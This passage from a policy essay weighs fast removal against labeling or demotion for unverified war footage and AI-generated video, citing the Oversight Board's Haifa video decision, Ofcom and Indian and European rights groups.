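All these duties help most with people who follow the rules. A propagandist can run an open-weight model that adds no marks and then lie about where the video came from. Real footage with a false caption is the larger part of the problem, and none of the laws requires an AI label on it.

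### The case against fast removal

A platform that must decide within minutes will make more mistakes, and during a war it will remove some genuine recordings of attacks on civilians. In 2017 YouTube's software removed many videos of the war in Syria, including material that human rights groups were collecting as evidence. People who want to hide an attack can also report real footage as fake, and a government that can have footage removed may be a party to the conflict.

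Short deadlines make this worse because companies usually face penalties for leaving content up but not for taking too much down. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, warned that three hours leaves no time for meaningful human review and pushes platforms toward automated removal. European rights groups argued in 2022 that Article 36 gave the Commission too much power over speech in an emergency.

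The Oversight Board applies a test from international human rights law. A restriction on speech must follow clear rules, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting people's safety, and be the least intrusive way of achieving it. The Board holds that preventing people from being misled is not enough by itself. It concluded that removing the Haifa video would have gone too far but labeling it would have been proportionate.

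One reply is that leaving a false video up can also hurt people. Someone who believes a false video of a blocked road may take a more dangerous route, and restoring a deleted video is easier than undoing that choice. This argument is persuasive when a clip could get somebody hurt within the hour, but much weaker for footage that exaggerates damage in a distant city, where most viewers have no decision to make.

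Antoniou reports a different reply from Ofcom. Ofcom acknowledged that moderators may make more errors in a crisis, but stressed that its measures concern organization and don't require platforms to remove any particular content. That is a fair defense of a response team and a police channel, but it doesn't settle what the team should do with an unverified clip.

For such a clip, a sharing prompt or an "unverified" label is easier to justify than removal. If the footage turns out to be real, the company can withdraw the warning, and people will still have been able to watch the clip. Demotion falls between the two, since a genuine video may lose most of its audience before anyone corrects the mistake. The Board members who wanted to demote the Haifa video had a good case, because there was already strong evidence that it was fake.

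Platforms can avoid some of these judgments about footage by acting against deceptive accounts. Meta could have closed the page behind the Haifa video for misrepresentation and inflated engagement, whatever the video showed. But people filming under repressive governments often hide their identities too, so a new, anonymous account that posts dramatic footage may belong to a propagandist or to the only witness with a working internet connection.
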